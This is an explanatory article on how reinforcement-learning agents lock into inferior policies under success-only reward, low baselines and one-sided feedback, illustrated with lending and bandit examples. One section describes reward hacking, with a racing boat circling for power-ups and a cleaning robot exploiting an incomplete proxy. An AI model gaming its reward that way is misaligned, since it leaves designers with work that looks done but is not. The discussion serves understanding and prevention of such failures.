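# How rewarding only favoured outcomes biases what an agent learns

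## Reward, policy and coverage, and when unequal reward is a bias

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour so that actions that brought a high reward become more frequent. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes the method as central to many systems in robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare. Developers also use it to fit language models to human feedback.

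Designers mostly reward good outcomes. If the reward reinforces successes but carries little information about bad outcomes, actions the agent never tried and results nobody saw, the agent can settle on an inferior choice, stop visiting parts of its environment and keep making the same mistake for as long as it runs.

### A lender that learns whom to accept

Suppose a lender uses such an agent to decide on loans. The *state*, the situation in which the agent has to act, is the applicant's file (income, credit history, size of loan). The two *actions* are granting and refusing the loan. The *reward* comes later. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses a very simple scheme in which the reward is +1 if the borrower repays, −1 if the borrower defaults, and 0 if the loan is refused.

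The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state, such as a 90% chance of granting a loan to an applicant with a steady salary and a 20% chance for one without. If one applicant's loan has no effect on who applies next, the problem is a contextual bandit, which has one self-contained decision per situation. Games and robotics are harder because each action also changes the next situation. Lending can be like this too when decisions alter the population of borrowers. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this version of the lending problem.

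How does the policy change? One standard learning rule keeps a preference score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. After each decision it changes the score of the chosen action by

step size × (reward − baseline) × (1 − probability of that action)

and moves the other scores the opposite way. The *baseline* is a reference value, often the average of past rewards. Suppose the lender has averaged 0.2 per decision. A repaid loan then counts as +0.8 and a default as −1.2. A refusal, nominally worth nothing, counts as −0.2, so refusing loses a little probability as well. Without the baseline a refusal would change nothing at all.

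As an agent learns, its policy usually concentrates probability on fewer options. *Entropy* measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. If a lender grants half the applications of a given type, its policy has an entropy of one bit for that type, the maximum with two actions. If it grants 99%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and if it grants all of them, zero. Low entropy is not a fault in itself, because an agent that has learned the right answer should give it nearly every time.

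*Coverage* matters more for learning. It is the share of possible situations and actions that the agent still tries often enough to learn about. An agent gathers its own data, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) describes the resulting loop, in which stored experience shapes the current policy, the policy shapes the new data, and those data shape later versions of the policy. The lender adds to coverage only when it approves a loan, so it can refuse a thousand freelancers without learning anything more about them.

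*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise by calling a policy "exploring" if every group of applicants in the population has some chance of a yes. This does not require randomness, since a fixed rule of granting every *n*th application would qualify, so a policy can have very low entropy and keep its coverage. But the usual correction for unequal acceptance rates divides each observed result by the probability with which the policy said yes, so a borrower from a group with a 1% acceptance rate counts a hundredfold. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that such weights can make learning very noisy when the probability is small, which is why the definition of coverage includes "often enough".

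### Bias against which standard?

Every reward is meant to favour some outcomes over others. A chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and nobody considers that a bias.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, observe that people use "bias" sometimes as a neutral description and sometimes as a criticism, which confuses the debate. They deliberately define it neutrally, as deviation from a standard. There are as many types of bias as types of standard, so the word means little until someone names the standard.

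The standard is the policy that would best serve the designer's own stated goal if all outcomes were seen and counted. A bias is a systematic gap between that policy and the one the agent learned. In the lending case, Kilbertus and colleagues define the goal as the average of (probability of approval) × (probability of repayment − *c*) over everyone who applies. Here *c* is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even. The average covers all applicants because the cases in dispute are the rejected ones, and an average over loan recipients would leave them out. Pacchiano and colleagues measure the distance from the standard as regret, which is the sum over applicants of what the best possible rule would have earned in expectation minus what the lender's rule earned.

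Two lenders that both use the +1, −1 and 0 scheme show how the definition works. One refuses applicants who have a 30% chance of repaying. Each such loan would lose 0.4 on average and a refusal loses nothing, so the best policy also refuses them. The reward and the treatment of applicants are both unequal, but there is no gap between the lender's policy and the best policy, so there is no bias.

The other lender started with a rule that excluded freelancers and has never lent to one. In fact 80% of them would repay, and every refusal forgoes an expected gain of 0.6. The lender can't discover this error from its records, which look excellent because they cover only the loans it made, most of which went well. Pacchiano and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling false rejection, and contrast it with a false acceptance, which is corrected as the defaults come in. The error is "systematic" in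 the sense that more experience of the same kind will never correct it, though it would average out a run of bad luck.

This definition of bias takes the designer's goal as given. Reuel and Ma point out that an agent can maximise its reward without any regard to fairness between individuals or groups. If a lender's owners want only profit and its agent finds the most profitable policy, the lender counts as unbiased here, however lopsided its lending. Any complaint about that lending is a complaint about the goal. Designers can include fairness in the goal, as Kilbertus and colleagues do by subtracting a penalty for unequal benefit between two groups, and the same policy may then fall short of it. It seems worth distinguishing a flawed goal from a failure to learn what the designer wanted.

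A more practical problem is that nobody can look up the standard, because a refused applicant has no repayment record. Researchers get around this by building environments in which they know every outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues, for example, compare their lending algorithm with an agent that has access to all the true labels, a comparison that a real bank can't make.

### Three routes to a biased policy

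The fault can lie in the update rule. Under *success-only reinforcement*, the agent strengthens whatever led to a favoured outcome and doesn't update on other outcomes. A lender that learned from repaid loans and discarded defaults would drift towards lending to applicants who repay only 30% of the time, because each repayment raises the score for granting a loan and nothing lowers it. If success earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the designer wants only successes, skipping the failures still leaves the average direction of learning correct. But in any single run, an option that happens to succeed early becomes more probable, so the agent tries it more often and reinforces it further. The agent can then converge on that option even though a better one exists (*lock-in*).

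Even when the update is flawless, outcomes may be missing. This happens under *one-sided feedback*, also known as selective labels, where the agent sees the result only after one kind of decision. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives hiring as an example alongside lending, since an employer observes job performance only in the people it hired.

The reward can also have the wrong sign or scale, so that it encourages behaviour nobody intended. The Center for Human-Compatible AI describes a maze in which a badly specified reward leads the agent to avoid the task altogether to minimise the time taken. The reverse error, a bonus for every step, rewards the agent for staying in the task rather than finishing it (survival bias). A lender that rewarded its agent for each month an account stayed open would have the same problem.

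Nothing stops one system from having all of these at once.

### Unrepresentative data, sparse reward and reward hacking

Several better-known problems look similar, and the borders are not perfectly clean.

One-sided feedback is most similar to unrepresentative training data, but differs in that the learner's own decisions select the data. When a bank trains a model on loans from one city and uses it in another, the data is unrepresentative for reasons unrelated to the model's decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues show that, under one-sided feedback, the cases a lender sees follow the distribution of applicants multiplied by the policy's probability of approving them. *Don't Throw it Away!* also distinguishes this selection from label bias, where the recorded labels are biased.

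De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard statistical corrections for a skewed sample often cannot solve this problem, even when no hidden variable influenced the decisions. Reweighting can give more weight to a group that appears rarely in the data, but it cannot correct for a group that is absent, like the freelancers. Over time, one-sided feedback also becomes unrepresentative data, because a lender's past policy determined which loans are in its archive. A lender that trains a new model on that archive inherits the old exclusions.

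*Sparse reward* means reward that is rare but accurate. An agent that gets +1 for escaping a maze and 0 at every other moment may wander for a very long time before it learns anything. This slowness is not bias, because the reward ranks outcomes correctly and enough exploration would lead the agent to the right behaviour. But sparse reward makes lock-in more likely, since a learner that has succeeded only three times will build on those three successes. Designers can add bonuses for subgoals to make the reward less sparse, but the agent may then collect the bonuses and never reach the goal.

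*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in the measure. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the conditions for it. The proxy is the reward the agent receives, and the true reward expresses what the designer wants. The pair is *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

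In their cleaning robot example, the proxy reward omits some good outcomes. The house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth twice as much. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, at least among deterministic plans, because no plan that the proxy ranks higher has a lower true reward. But the robot still has no reason to clean the kitchen. It can collect the full proxy reward of 2 and miss a third of the true reward. A reward that omits some good outcomes can therefore leave an agent short of the designer's goal even without hacking.

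Hackability is also a poor test for bias in the other direction, because it catches too much. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and therefore useless, so nearly every proxy is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability also leaves open whether the policy that training produces does good or harm. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mixed results, in which optimising hand-built proxy rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

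*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that some existing policy visits, which is closer to how designers come to trust a proxy in practice. It defines hacking as optimisation that breaks this correlation and leaves the agent worse, by the true reward, than the policy it started from. Coverage matters here too, because a correlation measured where the old policy went may not hold elsewhere.

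You can roughly distinguish reward hacking from lock-in by the agent's score on the reward it was given. An agent that hacks its reward scores well on that proxy but badly on the true goal, while a locked-in agent falls short on both. For example, the lender that never tries freelancers measures profit accurately but earns less than it could. The two problems overlap when the sign or scale of the reward encourages something unintended, and which name to use in those cases is mostly a matter of taste.

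### What proofs, experiments and records can establish

A proof establishes that a failure is possible, given its assumptions. For example, Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender with hard cut-offs can fail to reach the best policy however long it learns, if it starts too strict and its updates never turn an earlier rejection into an approval. The proof doesn't establish how many banks use such software.

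Experiments establish cause because the researcher runs the same learner twice, changes only the reward, the update or the feedback, and compares the results. In a simulation, the researcher also knows every outcome, including those the agent never saw, and can directly measure how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. However, the result is established only for that learner and that environment. In a lending simulation, for example, borrowers repay according to a formula that someone chose.

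Records of real decisions can show that lenders, employers or courts turned away people who would have done well. They are weak evidence of the cause, because a bank's refusals reflect old rules, staff discretion and the law as well as feedback. They also provide a weak benchmark, because outcomes are missing for the people who were turned away. An analyst can draw conclusions about those people only if some of the missing information becomes available by chance, for example when similar applicants are sent to two loan officers, one stricter than the other.

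## Mathematical results on how an agent gets stuck on what it happened to try

An agent can get locked in even when each update points the right way on average. This is easiest to see by working through a single update. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derived how one update affects every answer a language model might give, including those it didn't give.

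### One update on three answers

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. Answer A is wrong and has a probability of 0.5. Answers B and C are both right (two valid proofs of the same theorem, say) and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The model keeps a score for each answer, and the *softmax* formula converts scores into probabilities, written π:

π(B) = exp(score of B) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all three answers

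*Policy-gradient* methods move the scores in whatever direction increases an objective fastest. For one sampled answer, the objective that Zhu and colleagues analyse is R × π(sampled answer), where R is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Differentiating the softmax formula gives the update. With a step size of 1,

change in the sampled answer's score = R × π(sampled) × (1 − π(sampled))

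change in any other answer's score = −R × π(sampled) × π(other)

If the model samples B, B's score rises by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, A's falls by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and C's falls by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by exp(change in score), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the model samples A instead, R is −1, so A's score falls by 0.25, while B's rises by 0.15 and C's by 0.10.

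| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| After rewarding B | 0.435 | 0.374 | 0.190 |
| After penalising A | 0.406 | 0.363 | 0.230 |

C is a right answer, but it lost about 5% of its probability because the model happened to sample B, another right answer. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so B's gain must be offset by losses elsewhere, and the update lowers the probability of every answer the model didn't sample.

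The penalty on A raises the probability of both right answers. It divides A's lost probability among the other answers according to the probabilities the model already gave them, so C would have risen just the same if it had been wrong. Penalties therefore work well only when the model's remaining options are decent. Zhu and colleagues also trained language models on each kind of update separately, and found that rewards alone narrowed the range of answers.

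### The same average, different runs

The learning rule in the lending example had no leading factor of π(sampled). That rule comes from increasing the logarithm of the probability, which is the more common choice. If you average its updates over all the answers the model might sample, weighted by how often it samples them, you get

expected change in an answer's score = π(answer) × (R(answer) − average R)

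Adding a constant to every reward raises R(answer) and the average by the same amount, so the expected change stays the same. Suppose A earns 0 and the right answers, B and C, earn 1. The average reward is 0.5 and the expected changes are −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. If we subtract 1 from every reward, A earns −1, B and C earn 0, and the expected changes are still −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10.

Rewarding only successes and penalising only failures are equivalent on average, but individual runs differ. With rewards of 1 and 0, the model learns only when it samples a right answer, and each time the other right answer loses some probability. With rewards of 0 and −1, it learns only when it samples the wrong answer, A, and both right answers gain probability.

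The two models still differ after A has almost disappeared. The model that earns 1 for a right answer keeps updating, and each draw of B or C makes the other less likely. These effects cancel on average, but nothing restores the balance if one answer happens to be drawn several times in a row. The model that earns 0 for a right answer stops changing.

The log-probability rule has this invariance, but the probability-weighted rule does not. It counts common answers twice, because the model samples them more often and because the extra factor gives them more weight. If all three answers earned 1, so that the reward carried no information, the average update would still raise the score of A by 0.06 and lower those of B and C, only because A started as the most probable answer.

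Subtracting a baseline from the reward is the same as adding a constant to it. Textbooks recommend this because a well-chosen baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, but the baseline also affects learning in other ways.

### Two options paying 1 and 0

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied one of the easiest possible learning problems, a bandit with a single situation and two options, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other always 0.

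Their learner used *natural policy gradient*, a variant that divides the update by the probability of the option drawn, so a rare option gets a large push when it does come up. Let *p* be the probability of the better option, θ its lead in score over the worse one, α the step size and *b* the baseline. Then

after drawing the better option, θ changes by α(1 − b)/p

after drawing the worse option, θ changes by αb/(1 − p)

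The average of the two changes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly α for any baseline, so the learner moves in the right direction on average.

With a baseline of −1, the learner treats rewards of 1 and 0 as 2 and 1. Drawing the worse option now lowers θ, which makes the learner more likely to draw it again and lower θ further. The better option gets twice the credit, but only if the learner draws it. Chung and colleagues ran this learner 100 times at each of three step sizes, with 200 steps per run. The number of runs that ended on the option with reward 0 rose with the step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 out of 100.

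Their Proposition 1 shows that running the learner for longer wouldn't rescue all of these runs. For any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, the learner has a probability above zero of drawing the worse option at every step forever. If the starting value θ₀ is zero or less, the paper gives a lower bound on that probability:

(1 − e^θ₀) × (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

With θ₀ = −1, α = 1 and b = −1, the learner starts with a 27% chance of choosing the better option, and the formula gives 0.632 × 0.865, or about 0.547. You can check this by following a learner that keeps drawing the worse option. Its probability of doing so is 0.731 on the first step, then 0.914, 0.970 and 0.989. The product of the whole infinite sequence is about 0.637, so this learner has roughly a 64% chance of never trying the better option.

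The bound holds in that example, but the printed formula contains a slip. The proof replaces a sum over steps 1, 2, 3 and so on with an integral that begins at 1. The terms shrink from step to step, so this integral is smaller than the sum, and the argument needs something at least as large. Starting the integral at 0 repairs it and gives

(1 − e^θ₀)^(1 + 1/(α|b|))

which is about 0.40 in the example. For a learner that starts further behind, the slip matters. At θ₀ = −4 the printed formula gives 0.975 and the true probability is about 0.972, so the supposed lower bound is too high. The qualitative result, that permanent lock-in has a positive probability, survives the correction.

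The low baseline causes this. With a baseline of 0, drawing the worse option leaves θ unchanged, so the learner stays where it is until it draws the better one. With any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, drawing the worse option also raises θ.

Noise can't explain the difference between low and high baselines, because the variance of the update is lowest at b = 1 − p and rises equally on both sides. Chung and colleagues prove that a baseline more than 1 below that point can produce permanent lock-in. A baseline less than 1 away on either side leads to the better option. For a baseline more than 1 above it, they prove only that θ will at some time exceed any given level, not that it will stay there. They call the behaviour under low baselines *committal*, since the agent commits to whatever it has just done.

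### A middling option as a trap

The problem can also occur with more sensible baselines than −1, which is an odd choice when the rewards are 0 and 1. In a three-option bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the learner can settle on the second-best option even with the baseline that minimises noise.

If the learner starts with equal probabilities, the minimum-variance baseline is the average of the three rewards, about 0.57. The middling option's reward of 0.7 is 0.13 above this baseline, so drawing it makes it more likely to be drawn again. The baseline gives less weight to an option as that option approaches certainty, because its gradient shrinks. As the learner keeps drawing the middling option, the baseline therefore falls towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, and the middling option's reward exceeds it by more. Chung and colleagues prove that this has a nonzero probability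 of continuing forever.

They also prove that any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads the learner to the best option with certainty, even though such a baseline makes the updates noisier. With a baseline of 0.8, the three options count as +0.2, −0.1 and −0.8, so only the best one becomes more likely when it is drawn. A designer has to know the rewards of the best and second-best options to choose such a baseline, which is most of what the learner was supposed to find out.

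In simulations that began with 88% of the probability on the worthless option and under 1% on the best, some runs with the minimum-variance baseline got stuck on the middling option. More runs got stuck there when the baseline was half a point lower, and none did when it was half a point higher. When the options started with equal probabilities, the minimum-variance baseline performed very well across 40 runs, even though failure from that exact starting point has been proved possible. Such failure is evidently rare at the small step size used in the simulations, but a bad start makes it much more common.

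### How quickly an agent may commit

A baseline can make a learner commit too fast, and so can the choice of update rule. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares update rules by their *committal rate*. Suppose the agent draws the same option at every step forever. The committal rate is the largest power *k* for which the total probability of the other options falls at least as fast as 1/tᵏ, where *t* is the number of steps. The rate is 1 if that probability falls like 1/t, and infinite if it falls exponentially.

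The main theorem is that a rule is guaranteed to reach the best option only if its committal rate on every inferior option is at most 1. The chance of drawing one option forever is the product of its probabilities at each step. If the leftover probability is 1/t from the second step onwards, the product is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which equals 1/T after T steps and approaches zero, so the agent eventually tries something else. If the leftover is 1/t², the product is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which approaches ½, so the agent has an even chance of never trying anything else.

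Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Each draw of an option raises its score in proportion to (1 − its probability), so the increases shrink as the option becomes more likely. If the agent keeps drawing the same option, its score grows only like the logarithm of *t*, and the probability of choosing anything else falls like 1/*t*, which is just slow enough that the agent will eventually try another option.

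Natural policy gradient lacks this fading factor. Every draw adds at least a fixed amount to the option's score, so the score grows in proportion to *t* and the leftover probability shrinks exponentially. The same happens with normalised gradient, which rescales every update to a fixed length. For both rules, Mei and colleagues prove that if every option gives a positive reward, the agent can converge on any of them, including the worst.

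If the agent could compute the exact gradient instead of estimating it from its own draws, natural and normalised gradients would close the gap to the best policy exponentially fast, while ordinary policy gradient would close it only at a rate of 1/t. Mei and colleagues prove that an agent relying on its own draws faces a trade-off between speed and reliability. Their result covers any rule that commits to some inferior option as quickly as to the best one, and under which drawing the best option more often never makes it less likely to be chosen. Such a rule can't both be certain of reaching the best option and have any chance of converging faster than 1/t.

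Many popular training methods, including PPO, build on natural policy gradient. Mei and colleagues suggest that this is why the same reinforcement-learning program can succeed or fail depending on its random seed. That seems plausible, though their theorems don't cover PPO's limits on the size of each update. They suggest running the program several times and keeping the best result. At the 22% failure rate in the two-option experiment, the chance that five independent runs would all fail is about 1 in 2,000.

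A low committal rate is necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it. An agent that never updates has a committal rate of zero and learns nothing. An agent whose baseline exceeds the best available reward lowers the probability of every option it draws, so its policy never settles.

For ordinary softmax policy gradient, later proofs have established most of the guarantee. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) covers noisy rewards with a small constant step size, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant step size. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee, under some conditions, to policies that compute their scores from features of the options.

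So the simplest method escapes permanent lock-in, at least in bandits, but it may take a very long time. In experiments by Chung and colleagues, ordinary policy gradient with a negative baseline could still stay near the worse option. A designer who has to stop training at some point can't distinguish this from permanent lock-in.

### Two remedies

The first remedy is to use the *value* of the current policy, meaning the average reward it earns, as the baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline reaches the best option with probability 1, and that the expected shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/t.

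The proof begins with how the value changes as the policy narrows. Suppose the agent in the three-option bandit has reached a 99% chance of choosing the middling option, with 0.5% on each of the others. The value of its policy is then 0.698. Drawing the middling option again would count as a success of 0.7 without a baseline, but only 0.002 with the value baseline. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an option's reward can exceed the value by no more than the total probability of the other options. The push toward an option therefore shrinks as its probability approaches 1, and the committal rate drops from infinity to 1.

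The agent then keeps drawing the other options from time to time. Each draw of the best option raises its probability and the policy's expected reward. Once the best option is more than 7/3 times as likely as the worthless one, the expected reward exceeds 0.7, and every later draw of the middling option lowers that option's probability. The rest of the proof shows that the expected reward never falls from one step to the next, so it must converge. It can't converge to the reward of an inferior option, because the probability of the best one never sinks to zero. With noisy rewards, the expected reward can fall on an unlucky step, so the proof needs a shrinking step size to keep it rising on average.

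Variance plays no part in this argument. It grows without limit as the policy narrows, with or without the baseline.

Even with this guarantee, the agent can take a very long time to escape. In one simulation with 20 options, the best gave an average reward of 0.97 and the runner-up 0.95, with noise of about 3 in either direction. The agent started with an 88% chance of choosing the runner-up and took about eight million steps to move to the best option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* also assumes the agent knows the true value of its policy, but a real agent has to estimate that value from the same lopsided experience that got it stuck.

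The other remedy is to let a separate sampling rule, rather than the policy alone, choose what the agent tries. Chung and colleagues do this and divide each update by the probability that the rule would choose that option. If ε is the smallest probability that the rule gives to any option at step *t*, their Proposition 3 guarantees that the learned policy approaches the best option as long as t × ε² grows without limit. This holds for noisy rewards and for any bounded baseline, including the baseline of −1 that caused the failures above.

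In the proof, the division makes each option's score rise on average by α × (its mean reward − b) per step, however rarely the agent draws it. The best option's expected lead over any other therefore grows in proportion to *t*. Each update can deviate from this trend by at most a constant divided by ε. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds sums of such deviations, then shows that the probability of them cancelling the lead falls roughly like exp(−constant × t × ε²).

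The condition quantifies "often enough" in the definition of coverage. A fixed 5% chance for every option satisfies it, and so does a chance that shrinks over time, provided it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. In the locked-in runs, the better option's probability shrank exponentially.

Giving every option a minimum probability makes the agent keep choosing options it has good reason to think are bad. A lender that approved a random 5% of the applicants with a 30% chance of repaying would lose an average of 0.4 on each of those loans, or 0.02 per applicant of that type. Mei and colleagues also point out that a minimum probability is impractical when there are very many options and impossible when there are infinitely many. A language model choosing among whole essays is close to the second case.

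Designers often add an entropy bonus instead, which keeps the policy from becoming certain but also from settling completely on the best option.

### Exact rewards, partial rewards and longer tasks

Most of the failure proofs concern bandits with exact rewards. This restriction matters less for a proof that a method can fail, because a bandit is a special case of a longer task, and a method that can fail on bandits has no general guarantee.

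The result from Mei and colleagues also depends on their assumption that every option has a reward above zero. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, with no baseline, sampling a wrong answer changes no scores, so repetition can't entrench it. A wrong answer can become entrenched only under some further condition, such as a partial reward, like the 0.7 above, or a baseline so low that a reward of zero counts as a success. When there are several right answers, the agent may stop giving some of them, which is a bias only if the designer wanted the whole range.

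Chance can also supply the partial reward, as it did for the lender that learned only from repaid loans.

The effect of baselines in longer tasks is less settled. Chung and colleagues tested theirs on a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms, with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 in the two rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest. Under natural policy gradient, with a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance one, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines kept the policy's entropy up and earned more reward, though still less than the maximum possible. With ordinary policy gradient, the same comparison showed little difference. When they rescaled the baselines to make the difference visible, the higher ones again produced more entropy, but the agent earned less reward. More exploration evidently doesn't always increase reward, and Chung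 and colleagues don't fully understand why the two methods differ.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* extends its guarantee from bandits to tasks with many situations. The extended proof assumes that training has some chance of starting in every situation, so it doesn't apply to an agent that always starts in the same room and has stopped visiting the others.

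## Mathematical results on outcomes seen only after a yes

An agent in a bandit learns something from every option it tries. A lender with one-sided feedback learns nothing from a refusal.

Each case has features *x* (the applicant's file), a decision *d* (1 for yes, 0 for no) and an outcome *y* (1 for repayment, 0 for default). The lender always sees *x* but sees *y* only if *d* = 1. If the lender refuses, it earns a fixed amount that it knows in advance.

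Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced the problem of learning from outcomes seen only after a yes, calling it "apple tasting". *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) describes the original model, in which a learner predicts whether each apple is fresh or rotten and tastes only the apples it accepts, so it detects every rotten apple it accepts but none of the fresh ones it rejects. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the problem its other name, *selective labels*, in 2017. A common example is bail, where a judge can find out whether a defendant would reoffend only by releasing them.

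One-sided feedback also limits the goals a lender can train a model towards. A lender might want to penalise the model for each rejected applicant who would have repaid, but Kilbertus and colleagues point out that the lender can't compute this penalty, because it depends on outcomes that never happened.

### Five loans per group

Suppose a lender breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay. On the scale that Kilbertus and colleagues use, a repaid loan is then worth 0.3 points, a default −0.7 and a refusal 0. The lender makes five trial loans to each group of applicants. It keeps lending to a group as long as at least 70% of that group's borrowers have repaid, which means at least four of the five after the trial loans.

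In a group where 80% would repay, the probability that three or fewer of the five do so is

1 − 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.26

so the lender wrongly drops this group about a quarter of the time. In a group where only 60% would repay, the probability that four or more do so is

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.34

so the lender wrongly keeps this group about a third of the time.

After five loans, mistaken acceptances are the more common error. But the lender keeps lending to the 60% group, and the group's record drifts towards 60%. After 100 more loans, the chance that its record is still 70% or better is only about 3%. The 80% group gets no more loans once the lender drops it, so its record stays at three out of five or worse.

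The lender loses 0.1 points per applicant for as long as either error lasts. Over the next 1,000 applicants, it loses 100 points through the mistaken refusal. It loses about 10 through the mistaken acceptance if it reviews the group after 100 loans and stops lending to it.

Reviewing the records after every loan makes the lender more likely to drop the good group by mistake. A group that repaid four of its first five loans is dropped if it defaults on the sixth, because four out of six is below 70%. That one extra loan raises the chance of wrongly dropping the 80% group from 26% to 34%. Extending the trial from five loans to 20 lowers the chance to about 9%, but the lender also has to make 20 loans to every bad group.

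### The hot stove effect

The same asymmetry affects anyone who learns from experience and avoids what went badly. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which jumps on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves as well. Tests on volunteers have given different estimates of its strength, as Fujikawa (2009) notes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*.

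Denrell and March model adaptation as a process that repeats successful actions, either through individual learning or through competition that spreads successful practices. They show that this process is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. People or firms may therefore look timid even if they don't dislike risk.

A simple learner can abandon the better of two options because that option's rewards vary. Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives +1 with a probability of 60% and −1 otherwise, an average of 0.2. The learner chooses the risky option until its running total falls below zero, then switches to the safe one for good. The probability that this ever happens is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds, so most such learners abandon the better option. None would abandon it if it gave exactly 0.2 each time.

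A learner is more likely to abandon an unfamiliar option because it has no earlier gains to offset a bad result. If the learner already had a running total of +10 from the risky option, the probability of ever abandoning it would be only about 1%.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias but makes the learner more likely to persist with poor options. In the example, a more patient learner might give up the risky option when the total reaches −3 instead of −1. Its chance of abandoning the option when it is good drops from 67% to 30%. But if the risky option wins only 40% of the time, the patient learner takes 15 tries on average to give it up, compared with five for the impatient one.

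This bias can arise even when learners only try a disappointing option less often, as when a firm prefers graduates of one university but still hires a few from another. Denrell (2024) studies such cases in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In his example, the option is worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative one.

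The bias arises because the first two results carry more weight when fewer samples follow them. If they average +1, the learner takes ten more samples, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the learner takes only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3. Denrell proves that the expected final average is too low for any distribution of results, provided that a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample. The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling for long enough.

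A Bayesian learner, who starts with correct beliefs about the range of options and gives each result its proper weight, has no bias on average. But Denrell proves that when options and results are normally distributed, most Bayesian learners still end up with a belief below the average value of the options. Low first impressions mostly stay low because the learner gets little new evidence, while high ones get tested and some fall. The minority with high beliefs are further from the average, so they offset the majority with low beliefs.

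Other people can interrupt the process. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, points out that friends and employers push people into activities they would otherwise avoid. A lender gets this kind of correction only if something makes it accept applicants its rule would refuse.

### Retraining on accepted cases

Kilbertus and colleagues show why retraining a lending model every month on the latest repayments can fail to fix its errors, even with plenty of data. If the lender's records contain no freelancers, two rules that differ only in how they treat freelancers get the same score on those records. One of the rules with the best score therefore still refuses freelancers.

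They illustrate the problem with a simulated bank that uses FICO scores, a common American credit score, and breaks even at 70% repayment. The bank starts with a fixed cut-off, collects repayment data from the applicants above it, fits a standard statistical model (logistic regression) and sets a new rule. The simulation drew 10,000 applicants' scores for each starting cut-off. Starting at 650 or higher led to essentially useless lending rules, while low starting cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal ones. The high cut-offs did produce equal acceptance rates for the simulated black and white applicants, so a fairness check based only on acceptance rates would not have revealed the problem.

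Kilbertus and colleagues also put a number on how hard it is to recover over many rounds. Suppose the lender starts out stricter than the best rule, and each update has at most a small probability δ of approving anyone whom the previous rule refused. After *T* updates, the probability that the lender still hasn't reached the best rule is at least 1 − T × δ, or at least 90% for 100 updates with δ = 0.001. (The formal definition in the paper has the relation between old and new refusals the wrong way round, but the explanation in words is right and the result follows from it.)

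How small δ is depends on the learning method. Some methods change their rule only when the rule makes an error on the training data. A lender whose approved borrowers all repay sees no errors, so such a method keeps rejecting the same applicants. Real repayment data are noisier, and a model can also extrapolate from accepted applicants to those just below the cut-off, as it did after the lenient starts in the FICO example.

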